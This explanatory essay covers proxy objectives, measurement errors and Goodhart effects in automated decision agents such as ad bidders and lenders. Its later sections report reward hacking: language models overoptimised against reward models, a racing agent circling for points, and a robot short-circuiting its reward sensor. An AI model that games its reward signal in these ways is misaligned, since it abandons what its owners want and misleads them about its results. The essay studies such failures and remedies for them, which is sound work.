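# Proxy objectives and corrupted input data in automated decision agents, and the safeguards that catch bad inputs

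## How an automated decision agent uses data, and two ways its target can be wrong

Businesses leave many small, repeated decisions to software, such as how much to bid for an advertisement, what price to show, how much stock to order, and whether to grant a loan. A *decision agent* is software that chooses and carries out actions like these by itself to raise some measured quantity. It may be a bidding algorithm, or a language model that can query a database and place orders.

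The *true objective* is what the owner wants the agent to achieve. For a shop that advertises, this is extra profit. No database records extra profit directly, so the owner sets the agent to raise a quantity that the business can record, such as the number of sales that follow a click on an advertisement. This quantity is the *proxy objective*. If it is a poor stand-in for the true objective, or if the records of it are false, the agent takes wrong actions and repeats them in every auction or loan application it handles.

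### The decision loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop in which such an agent works, with lending as a recurring example. The lender's true objective depends on an applicant's ability to repay a loan, which it cannot observe, so it uses records of whether past borrowers repaid as a proxy. A model trained on these records and on borrowers' features, such as credit scores, uses a new applicant's features to estimate the probability of repayment. A decision rule turns the estimate into an action. In a fully automated system the rule is usually a threshold, so the agent lends whenever the probability exceeds a fixed value. Once the borrower repays or defaults, the lender adds the borrower's features and outcome to the data for the next round of training.

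The agent's actions therefore shape the data it later learns from, and this path from action back to data is a *feedback loop*. Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops by which of five parts of the process the decision changes. It can change the training data, since a lender gets no repayment record from an applicant it turned away. It can change the outcome, since charging a risky borrower more interest makes default more likely. It can change the recorded features, as when a repaid loan raises a credit score, or the person behind them, as when recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions. It can also change who uses the system. If a speech assistant works badly for non-native speakers and they stop using it, later training data come only from native speakers, and the model may get even worse for the people who left.

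Feedback can be useful, and control engineers build it into systems on purpose. A bidding agent, for example, relies on feedback to lower its bids when spending runs ahead of the budget.

### Why businesses use proxies

Some true objectives cannot be observed, while others are only expensive to measure. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives criminal behaviour as an example of the first kind, since courts and police hold records of arrests, not offences. A clinic could assess a patient's health needs in detail, but practical barriers usually prevent it. An agent's owner can therefore pay for a better measurement of health needs, but not for a complete list of crimes.

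Extra profit from advertising is hard to measure because it depends on what customers would have bought without the advertisement, which no one can observe for any single customer. An advertiser can estimate it for a group by withholding the advertisement from some people at random and comparing sales. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, examined 25 such experiments with large American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish a very good campaign from a bad one. The intervals were wide because individual purchases vary so much, with a standard deviation commonly ten times the average. At that level of variation, even an experiment with a million customers in each of two groups has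 a 95% interval of about plus or minus 2.8% of average sales. That interval can easily include both a cheap campaign paying for itself and the same campaign losing everything it cost. The problem is far worse for a bidding agent, which needs an estimate for each auction.

In other businesses, the true objective is measurable but hard to move. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) gives the example of Netflix, where the "north star", the metric that directly measures business success, can be whether members keep their subscriptions. A company can measure retention at the end of an experiment, but most product changes, such as a new recommendation algorithm, affect it so little that only a very large experiment would detect the effect. Engagement responds more readily, so experimenters use it to predict the effect on retention.

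Chou proposes deciding each experiment on a weighted sum *aP* + (1 − *a*)*Y*, where *P* is the estimated effect on the proxy, *Y* is the estimated effect on the north star, and *a* lies between 0 and 1. The best *a* is higher when true effects on the proxy have closely tracked true effects on the north star in past experiments. The proxy helps because it is less noisy than the north star, so the best *a* falls as the experiment grows and noise shrinks, reaching zero in an infinitely large experiment. With the settings of Chou's main simulation, the paper's approximate formula gives the proxy a weight of about 93% for 1,000 people in each group and 11% for 20,000. The two metrics are on different scales in that simulation, so the percentages show the direction of the shift better than its size.

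A proxy that responds quickly is no use if it moves in the opposite direction from the long-term outcome. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) scores candidate proxies on sensitivity and on agreement with the long-term outcome, using decisions from 554 experiments. Measured agreement can be misleading because chance errors in the proxy and the outcome are correlated within an experiment, so the two can rise together even when the proxy doesn't predict the outcome.

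### A shop that bids for clicks

For example, suppose an online shop buys advertisements beside search results. Its true objective is extra profit. Its proxy is the number of sales that follow a click on one of its advertisements, with each sale credited to the last advertisement the customer clicked. The shop uses *target-cost bidding*, a form of automated bidding that aims for a set average cost per conversion. A *conversion* is any customer action the advertiser counts as a success, in this case a sale. The shop's target is an average of $40 per sale.

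The shop could get to $40 from its margins. *AiAds* (2019), which describes an automated advertising system for search, derives the highest acceptable cost per conversion as

sale value × sales per conversion ÷ (1 + required return).

If each conversion is one sale that brings in $60 before advertising costs, and the shop wants 50 cents of profit on each advertising dollar, the ceiling is $60 ÷ 1.5 = $40 per conversion. This calculation assumes that the advertisement caused every sale credited to it.

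A simplified version of the bidding rule is:

bid per click = target cost per sale × predicted sales per click.

For a click with a 2% chance of leading to a sale, the bid is $40 × 0.02 = $0.80. If the shop pays its full bid for 1,000 such clicks, it spends $800 and can expect 20 sales, which is $40 per sale. The bid rises to $1.20 for a click with a 3% chance and falls to $0.20 for one with a 0.5% chance, so the shop still bids $40 per expected sale.

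The shop writes the advertisements and sets a budget. According to Google's *About Target CPA bidding* (CPA stands for cost per action), the shop also chooses which conversions count and sets the average cost per conversion it would like to pay. The advertising platform predicts how likely each click is to convert and sets the bid. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* lists some of the signals used in the prediction, including the words of the search, the time of day and the user's device and location. For a search term with little history, the platform uses conversions from similar searches elsewhere in the shop's account.

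The platform gets its sales count from a tag, a small piece of code on the shop's website. When a customer clicks an advertisement, the browser stores an identifier in a cookie. When the customer buys something, the tag reads the cookie and sends the identifier to the platform with the purchase details, so the platform can match the sale to the click. When no match is possible, Google adds estimates, which it calls modeled conversions. In the shop's case, the tag reports every sale promptly and only once, and the platform matches each one to the right click.

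Real bidding systems also apply a multiplier to the bid. Badanidiyuru (2026), in *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions*, writes the bid as multiplier × target × predicted conversion probability, and shows that the multiplier should be 1 for an advertiser with no budget limit in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. Each conversion then costs, on average, the multiplier times the target, so a multiplier above 1 pushes the average cost above the target, while one below 1 gives up conversions the advertiser was willing to pay for. Badanidiyuru's bids are per showing of the advertisement, so if 5% of viewers click, the shop's $0.80 per click becomes 4 cents per showing. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only the next-highest bid. A shop that bids $0.80 might then pay $0.60 per click, or $30 per sale, so it can bid higher until its average cost per sale reaches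 $40.

A tight budget lowers the multiplier, and a platform can handle that in more than one way. Before August 17, 2026, a budget-limited Google Ads campaign with a target of $10 per conversion might have been getting conversions for $5. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* warned advertisers that from that date such a campaign would deliver conversions at closer to $10 unless they lowered the target. A carelessly chosen target therefore did less damage in budget-limited campaigns before the change.

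### The wrong proxy and the wrong measurement

The shop's setup can fail in two ways that look alike on a spending report. In a *proxy fault*, the agent is raising the wrong quantity, even though its records are accurate. A *measurement fault* occurs when the agent is raising the right quantity but the records of that quantity are wrong.

Liu and colleagues recount a well-known proxy fault in health care. An algorithm that selected patients for extra care used the cost of their treatment as a proxy for their health needs. Judged by cost, its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients faced barriers to getting care, so their costs were lower than those of equally ill white patients. When researchers compared the predictions with more direct measures of health, they found large racial disparities. These could have arisen even if every bill was correct.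 Shah (2021), in *New data exclusion controls for Smart Bidding*, gives an example of a measurement fault, in which an advertiser's conversion tracking breaks and underreports conversions for three days. Customers keep buying, and purchases may be a perfectly good goal, but the count is wrong.

A little algebra keeps the two apart. For any action the agent might take, let *V* be its value to the owner, *P* the true value of the proxy and *R* the recorded value of the proxy, all in dollars. Then

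*R* − *V* = (*P* − *V*) + (*R* − *P*).

The first bracket is the proxy fault and the second is the measurement fault. An audit that compares records with receipts can reduce only the measurement fault. Replacing the proxy changes the proxy fault, but the new proxy will also need accurate records.

The two faults need different remedies. After a measurement fault, the owner repairs the tag or the database and keeps the bad records away from the agent, but leaves the goal unchanged. Google's *About data exclusions* describes a tool that lets advertisers mark the affected dates so that the bidding system ignores clicks from that period. After a proxy fault, excluding data doesn't help because the records are accurate. The owner has to change which outcomes count toward the goal. On Google Ads, this can mean changing one setting. Google's *About primary and secondary conversion actions* divides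 conversions into "primary" ones, which normally guide bidding, and "secondary" ones, which normally appear only in reports.

An accuracy score isn't enough to show whether a proxy is wrong, because a model can predict medical costs accurately and still be a bad guide to medical need. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) notes this limitation in the usual comparisons of performance and offers a statistical test of whether an algorithm is predicting its intended target. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether a conclusion holds across several proxies and under different assumptions about how each relates to the real goal. Either check can expose a bad proxy, but passing it doesn't prove that a proxy is sound.

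Academic writing sometimes divides these problems differently. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates the unobserved outcome that people care about from the recorded label that a model predicts, and describes everything between them as a single "measurement model". That suits the paper's purpose, but a business that has to fix the problem needs the finer division. A problem is a measurement fault if a perfect record of the quantity the agent is supposed to raise would fix it.

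Both faults can occur at once and cancel each other out. Suppose a proxy overstates the value of every action by 25%, and the records leave out a fifth of that inflated value. The recorded figure is then correct (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). If an engineer restores the missing fifth, the agent's decisions get worse even though the data is more complete, because the agent now overvalues every action by 25%.

### Random noise and systematic error

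The difference between a measurement and the true value has a random part and a systematic part. JCGM's international vocabulary of measurement defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and notes that it is generally assumed to average zero. The rest is systematic error, which repetition does not remove. Statisticians also call a systematic difference "bias", without implying prejudice.

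Even when the shop's records are faultless, the platform's estimates contain random noise. Suppose 2% of clicks lead to a sale, and the platform estimates that rate from 1,000 clicks. It should see about 20 sales, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 4.4 sales. If its estimate is one standard deviation too low or too high, it bids $0.62 or $0.98 instead of $0.80. With 100,000 clicks, it would bid $0.78 or $0.82. Noise also affects the shop's measured cost per sale. Google recommends judging a campaign over a period with at least 30 conversions, but at 30 the count still varies by about 18% by chance. A month at $47 per sale, against a target of $40, doesn't necessarily mean that anything is broken.

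More data does not correct systematic error. If a stockroom sensor misses one item in ten as goods leave the shelf, its recorded total might be 88 or 93 after a hundred items, but after a million it will be very close to 900,000. An ordering agent that learns from those records will underestimate demand by 10% with high statistical confidence. Missing or duplicated sales records usually cause systematic error too, as does a badly chosen proxy. Another million accurate hospital bills would not have made the health-care algorithm any better at measuring who was ill.

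## Why optimisation makes errors in the target larger

An agent that picks the option with the highest recorded value tends to pick one whose recorded value is too high. This happens even if the records are right on average, because an error that raises an option's recorded value also makes the agent more likely to pick it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that anyone who takes unbiased estimates at face value and chooses the highest should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate.

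### Choosing the best of many noisy records

Suppose a shop tests several advertisements and keeps the one with the highest recorded profit. As before, *V* is an advertisement's true value to the shop and *R* is its recorded value, so the error is *e* = *R* − *V*. All three are in thousands of dollars a month, with the average advertisement at zero. If *V* and *e* are independent and follow normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations σv and σe, then

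expected *V* for a given *R* = *R* × σv² ÷ (σv² + σe²).

The fraction is the share of variation in the records that comes from real differences between advertisements. The formula also holds for the winner, because the other records carry no information about the winner's error.

If both standard deviations are 1, the fraction is one half and the records have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten advertisements looks worth about 2.2 but is worth about 1.1. With 100 draws, the highest is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 advertisements looks worth about 3.5 but is worth about 1.8.

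The gap between the shop's estimated and actual profit grows from about $1,100 to $1,800 a month. But its actual profit also grows by about $700 a month, and an advertisement chosen at random would only have been average. Optimising a proxy therefore does not always do harm. Gelman (2026) similarly points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the estimate of the winner's value is too optimistic, but the choice may still be a good one.

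*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies the two questions separately for A/B tests, which randomly assign customers to different versions of something. It defines *regret* as the true value of the best version minus the true value of the chosen one. In the paper's simulations, picking the version with the highest average gave the lowest regret whenever the versions really differed. Statistical corrections gave less biased forecasts of the winner's value when the differences were small or moderate. However, a correction can add so much variance that a manager can no longer tell whether the winner beats the version already in use.

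Expected disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good and the choice between them doesn't matter. In a correction to their earlier article, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose values are estimated with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85. If their true values are 1 apart, it is 0.54 (corrected from 0.22), and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, it is 0.07, and the best option is chosen 98% of the time.

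A decision agent needs an accurate forecast if it uses the recorded value to set a price. A bidding agent is more likely to win auctions where it has overestimated the chance of a sale, so it can pay too much even if its estimates are right on average across all auctions. Economists call this the winner's curse.

When some records are noisier than others, the highest record can also be the wrong choice. Suppose one advertisement has a record of 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a record of 3, based on only a few sales, with an error standard deviation of 2. With σv still at 1, the formula gives 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for the first and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 for the second, so the shop should keep the first.

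Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage*, because it pulls each estimate towards the average. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 167 experiments that Meta had run twice, on different samples, by comparing each estimate from the first run with the result of the second. Shrinking all the estimates at the same rate reduced the average error by 12% compared with no shrinkage. Shrinking large effects at a lower rate reduced it by 21%. The uniform rate had shrunk the largest estimates too much, because some product changes did have unusually large effects.

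The second rule is riskier when records can be corrupt. If the typical variance of true effects and the variance of the error are both 1, the second rule shrinks a record of 10 only to 9.6, while the uniform rule shrinks it to 5. The smaller correction is sensible if the 10 reflects a rare success, but if the 10 comes from a broken tag, the agent acts on nearly all of the error.

### One bad record among a thousand

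Suppose the shop runs 1,000 campaigns, which bring back an average of $1.20 for each dollar spent. The best brings back $1.50. Another brings back $0.80, but a misplaced decimal point changes its record to $8.00.

The average record rises only from $1.20 to about $1.207, and a manager who watches the average probably wouldn't notice. An agent that ranks the campaigns puts the faulty one first and moves the budget there. If the budget is $1 million and returns stay constant as spending grows, the shop gets back $800,000. It would have got $1.2 million by dividing the money equally, or $1.5 million by spending it all on the best campaign.

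The opposite mistake usually costs much less. If the decimal point had slipped the other way, the agent would have dropped that campaign. The shop would have lost money only if the campaign was the best one, and then only the difference between it and the second best.

A wider search makes it more likely that at least one record is badly inflated. The table uses the earlier example, where both standard deviations are 1, and adds a 1-in-1,000 chance that each record is too high by a further 20.

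| Options compared | Winner's recorded value, normal errors only | Winner's true value, normal errors only | Winner's true value, with rare inflated records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

With 1,000 options, there is a 63% chance that at least one record is inflated, and the agent almost always chooses an inflated record if there is one. With 10,000 options, the last column recovers only to about 1.1, because the agent is then choosing among about ten inflated records.

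Even so, the shop does better than it would by choosing at random. If the errors are independent of the true values, a better option needs less luck to win than a worse one, so it is at least as likely to win. The winner's expected true value therefore can't be lower than the average of all the options, however large the errors are. The shop with 1,000 campaigns was unlucky that the decimal point slipped on a poor one. If it had slipped on a campaign picked at random, the expected return would have been $1.20, and the shop would have lost only the gains from optimising.

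For optimisation to do worse than a random choice on average, the errors have to favour bad options. Systematic errors can do this. An error that adds the same amount to every record leaves the ranking unchanged, though it can still distort bids. But a proxy may give the most credit to the advertisements that cause the fewest extra sales, as some advertising measures do. If *c* is the covariance between the true value and the error, the earlier formula becomes

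expected *V* for a given *R* = *R* × (σv² + *c*) ÷ (σv² + σe² + 2*c*).

With σv = 1, σe = 2 and *c* = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25. Each extra dollar of recorded value predicts 25 cents less of true value, so the agent does more harm as it optimises harder. This happens even though both distributions are normal, so it doesn't require a heavy tail.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is too strong as a general law, because the best of 100 noisy advertisements really was better than the best of ten.

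In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) keep only the options whose recorded value exceeds a threshold, and study how the true value of those options changes as the threshold rises. The result depends largely on the tails of the two distributions. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Under a power law, for example, doubling a large value reduces the chance of exceeding it only by a fixed factor, such as 8. Under a normal distribution, the chance falls much faster.

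| Outcome | Expected true value as the threshold rises | A case in which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Rises to its maximum, and the record stays informative | Heavy-tailed true values, light-tailed independent errors |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, but the correlation with the record falls to zero | Normal true values and normal errors, with more variance in the true values |
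| Weak | Stays below a ceiling that is short of its maximum | Light-tailed true values, heavy-tailed independent errors |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Light-tailed true values, and heavy-tailed errors that are largest where the true value is smallest |

The advertisements with normal errors belong in the benign row. Among those with the very best records, the record has almost no correlation with true value, so it ranks them poorly, but they are still much better than average. The condition on the variances rules out cases like the one with a multiplier of −0.25. Independent normal errors give a positive multiplier whatever their variance.

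In the weak case, an extremely high recorded value is far more likely to come from a huge error than from a huge true value, so raising the threshold further mostly selects for error.

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove the strong case for one pair of distributions. The true value follows an exponential distribution, and the error follows a power law and tends to be larger when the true value is smaller. A high threshold therefore selects options with large errors, which are the worst ones. For one setting of the power law, the expected true value eventually falls by three quarters each time the threshold doubles. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because in this model a light tail makes large errors rare unless the true value is very small, so a large error is stronger evidence of a bad option. How the error depends on the true value can therefore matter as much as how heavy the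 error's tail is.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) defined "weak" and "strong" differently, using the correlation between record and true value among the top options. The effect is weak when this correlation is near zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and strong when it is negative, so that further optimisation does harm. In one of the paper's strong cases, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and independent errors follow a power law. As selection tightens, the average true value rises at first, then drops back towards one half, the average for a random choice. The 2025 definitions put this case in the weak row because the true value never approaches its minimum.

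El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough limit on how selective an agent should be when errors are like these. If the overall correlation between record and true value is 0.9, choosing fewer than about the top half of the options can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Few business metrics come close to that. But the rule depends on true values having an upper bound. When true values also had a heavy tail, though a lighter one than the errors, selection became harmful only at around the top one in four million.

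In one constructed case, the expected true value falls without limit as selection becomes more extreme. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, so checking its average and variance would not reveal the problem. But the tail of the error is slightly heavier for worse options, so extreme selection favours them.

Feedback loops may produce heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has already shown. The test used to choose the algorithm underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, which differed only in how quickly they adjusted their recommendations, test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the best test score got 61,099 on the test but only 986 on the true objective, where the best candidate got 56,539. This is a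 toy model, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat it as strong evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that a correlation of 0.8 across all candidates is a poor guide to how well the top scorer does on the true objective.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't know in advance when optimisation will turn harmful, because they can't write the true goal as a formula. They call the strong case a "plausible default" for such systems and want a limit on how far developers optimise them. The theorems don't establish that default, since each covers only particular distributions. A business is often in a better position, because it can occasionally run an experiment to measure whether harder optimisation still produces extra profit.

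### Reward models for language models

Language-model training provided some of the best-known experimental evidence that optimising a proxy can help at first and then do harm. A *reward model* predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers train a language model to get high scores from the reward model, so the score is a proxy for human approval.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this training continues. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised answers against the proxies using either reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model by trial and error, or best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the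 highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold-standard score eventually fell as optimisation continued, an effect they called *overoptimisation*.

For reinforcement learning, a simple formula described the gold-standard score:

gain = *d* × (α − β log *d*).

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. By this formula, the gain peaks at about 37% of the distance *d* at which it falls to zero. A developer who watched only the proxy score could optimise well past the peak without noticing.

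Later methods dropped the separate reward model and trained the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but overoptimisation persisted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that the same formula fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold-standard score. Correcting for answer length, which such training tends to exaggerate, did not help and may have made overoptimisation worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. Developers therefore had no simple rule from those experiments for how much further they could safely optimise with more data.

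Both sets of experiments used another model in place of people. The results therefore show how one proxy fails by the standard of a second, presumably better one, and actual human approval could peak at a different point.

### When the agent sees only corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines when an agent can allow for errors in its records. It starts from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and receives a reward in each state. It adds a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward that the agent observes. The agent's owner cares about the true reward, which the agent cannot observe directly.

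The definition covers both proxy faults and measurement faults. In one example, a boat-racing agent learns to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. In another, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

The first result is a "no free lunch" theorem about regret, which is the true reward an agent misses compared with one that knows which world it is in. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

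The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Suppose the records give campaign A a reward of 0.9 and campaign B a reward of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first world the records are accurate. In the mirror world the true rewards are 0.1 and 0.8, but the corruption reverses them, so the records look the same. The agent can't tell the worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it chooses A, it loses nothing in the first world and 0.7 in the mirror world. If it chooses B, the losses swap. Tossing a coin gives an expected loss of 0.35 in each world, and no strategy has a better worst case. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would also look the same in both worlds.

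An agent therefore needs some assumption about which records it can trust. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most *q* states are corrupt, and that the owner may know some states to be safe. These assumptions are still not enough for an agent that learns about each state only by visiting it. They construct cases in which such an agent does almost as badly as possible, even if it treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward.

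The first remedy is independent data, so that the agent doesn't have to rely on a possibly corrupt state for information about that state's own reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one from a safe state, or from more than 2*q* different states. In the second case a majority vote works, because at most *q* of the observations are wrong and all the correct ones agree. If at most one source can be wrong, three are enough. A shop could compare its advertising tag, its order database and its bank deposits. The sources have to fail separately, though. If the tag and the database both copy from the same faulty checkout system, the majority can be wrong even when the bank deposits are right.

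The second remedy, *quantilisation*, needs no extra data. The agent chooses at random among the options whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of picking the highest-scoring one. Everitt and colleagues took the idea from Jessica Taylor's 2016 work. They prove that if 0.1% of states are corrupt, a well-chosen threshold keeps the average regret to about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful.

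Suppose the shop's agent divides the budget equally among the 50 campaigns with the highest recorded returns. One is the faulty campaign, and the other 49 actually return $1.43 per dollar on average. The shop gets back about $1.42 per dollar, compared with $0.80 if it spends everything on the campaign with the highest recorded return. Dividing the money gives the same expected return as picking one of the 50 at random, with much less risk. A cap on spending per campaign works similarly.

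Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, while one, two or four good tiles were worth 0.9. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, so its observed reward was about 0.92 but its true reward was at most 0.03. With four good tiles, quantilising agents had average true rewards of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold. Results varied widely between runs because an agent that happens to pick the corrupt tile stays there.

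The threshold that the theory recommended, 0.8, did best with four good tiles. With only one, which breaks the assumption that good states are plentiful, its average true reward fell to 0.05, while a threshold of 0.2 achieved 0.38. The kind of randomness also matters. An agent that sometimes takes random actions gains little if most actions lead to the corrupt state, and a common method of this type had a true reward of only 0.03 to 0.11.

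Quantilisation gives up some recorded value in return for this protection. In the boat race the loss would be small, because circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy. Quantilisation protects against corrupt records only while they are rare among the top options. If a bad proxy inflates most of the top options, choosing randomly among them is no safer than taking the highest.

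## Misleading proxies in advertising, analytics and other businesses

Many advertisers, like the shop, credit each sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked. This rule, *last-click attribution*, counts only sales within a set period after the click, often seven days. Even if the tag records every sale correctly, the count includes sales to customers who would have bought anyway. Only *incremental* conversions, sales that would not have happened without the advertisement, add to the shop's profit.

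### Credit for sales that would have happened anyway

Advertisements tend to reach people who are already likely to buy. Someone who searches for a shop by name probably intends to visit it, and may click the shop's advertisement only because it is at the top of the page. *Incrementality Bidding & Attribution* (Lewis and Wong, 2018) adds that marketers deliberately target their best prospects. It concludes that automated buying tools "optimize for the 'wrong' metric."

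In their simplest model, a person's expected conversions are α + β*x*, where α is the number expected without advertising, *x* is the number of advertisements shown, and β is the number of conversions each one adds. An advertisement is worth buying if β times the gross profit per conversion exceeds its cost. This rule leaves out α because the shop would get those sales without advertising. But an agent that maximises credited sales will favour people with a high α, since they are the most likely to buy after a click.

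Suppose the shop with the $40 target bids on two kinds of search, and pays its full bid for each click.

| Search | Sales per 100 clicks | Sales without the advertisement | Bid at $40 per credited sale | Bid at $40 per extra sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's own name | 10 | 9 | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| "waterproof boots" | 3 | 0.5 | $1.20 | $1.00 |

The shop's report shows a cost of $40 per sale for both searches, which is the target. But 100 clicks on the shop's own name cost $400 and bring in one extra sale, while each extra sale from "waterproof boots" costs $48. The agent bids most for clicks on the shop's name, even though they add the fewest sales. If few rivals bid on the name, those clicks may cost much less than $4, which limits the waste.

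eBay found this problem in its own advertising. It stopped advertising on Google search in some cities and continued in others, having believed beforehand that the advertisements were good at producing extra sales. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report that the true returns were a fraction of the non-experimental estimates. Advertisements on searches for eBay's brand had no measurable short-term benefit. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) explains that eBay ranked high in the unpaid results and competitors' advertisements seldom appeared, so people simply clicked the free link.

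However, the car-shopping site Edmunds.com, which ranked lower in the unpaid results, ran a similar experiment and lost half its paid traffic when it stopped advertising on its brand name. Free links clearly did not replace all the paid ones, though lost visits do not necessarily mean lost sales. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* also cites a finding that, among firms whose competitors did not regularly bid on their brand names, only 11% stopped buying brand advertisements. The others may have had good reasons to continue, such as keeping rivals off the page, but they could not have learned from their last-click reports that the money might be wasted.

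### Last-click counts compared with experiments

eBay is one company, and a large and famous one. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, compared last-click counts with 2,226 experimental results from Meta's platforms. The results come from 998 randomised comparisons that US advertisers ran between November 2019 and March 2020, many of which measured several outcomes, such as page views and purchases. Each comparison withheld the campaign from a random group, typically 10% of the audience, and had at least a million people in the group eligible to see it.

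R² measures how well a metric predicts extra conversions per dollar. A perfect metric scores 1, and one that predicts no better than assigning every campaign the average scores 0. Seven-day last-click conversions scored 0.19.

Yet last-click counts ranked the campaigns well, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A measure can rank campaigns well and still have a negative R². Suppose three campaigns bring in 1, 2 and 3 extra sales per $100, and last-click attribution credits them with 2, 3 and 4. The ranking is correct, but the squared errors add up to 3. Guessing the average, 2, for every campaign would give squared errors that add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5.

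In the Meta data, last-click counts overstated extra conversions by a third on average, but the amount varied by industry. For online retailers, the ratio of credited to extra conversions was 1.2, and the raw count predicted extra conversions with an R² of 0.90. For travel companies, the ratio was 2.0, and the raw count was a worse predictor than simply using the average number of extra conversions.

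Gordon and colleagues then trained a model on the experiments to predict the incremental effect of campaigns that had no control group. Using only campaign settings, such as audience and budget, the model had an R² of 0.35. Adding the average outcome among people eligible to see the campaign raised this to 0.46, and adding the seven-day last-click count raised it to 0.85. A few more inputs brought it to 0.88. Last-click counts are therefore quite informative about a campaign's incremental effect, but an advertiser needs experiments to convert one into the other.

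The 0.88 may be slightly too high, because the researchers used data from the same people to calculate some of the inputs and the experimental results. They expect the effect to be small, since the median experiment had 7.4 million users. They also warn against applying the last-click results to search advertising. People on social media are usually browsing when an advertisement interrupts them, so a click followed by a purchase is better evidence that the advertisement worked than it would be on a search page.

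All three researchers have ties to companies that sell advertising. Moakler works at Meta. Gordon and Zettelmeyer once worked part-time for Facebook and now hold appointments at Amazon, whose advertising business uses a version of the method. Meta has built a similar product. These companies gain if advertisers trust their models, although the finding that last-click counts are too high does little to promote advertising.

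### Go/no-go decisions and maximisation

A manager who only has to decide whether a campaign was worth its cost can often rely on last-click counts. Gordon and colleagues assume that the manager approves a campaign if its extra conversions per dollar exceed a threshold, which they varied from 50% to 150% of the median for similar campaigns. Last-click counts led to a different decision than the experiment did in 12–20% of campaigns, compared with 8–12% for the predictive model. The two methods differ much less here than the figures of 0.19 and 0.88 would suggest.

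A threshold decision depends only on whether a campaign's result meets the threshold. Suppose a manager spends $100,000 on a campaign and wants at least 1,000 extra conversions. If the campaign produced 1,500 and last-click attribution credits it with 2,000, the count is a third too high, but the manager still makes the right decision. If last-click attribution always overstated conversions by a third, the manager would misjudge only campaigns that produced between 750 and 1,000, approving them by mistake. In the Meta data too, judging campaigns by last-click counts often meant approving unsuccessful ones but seldom meant rejecting successful ones.

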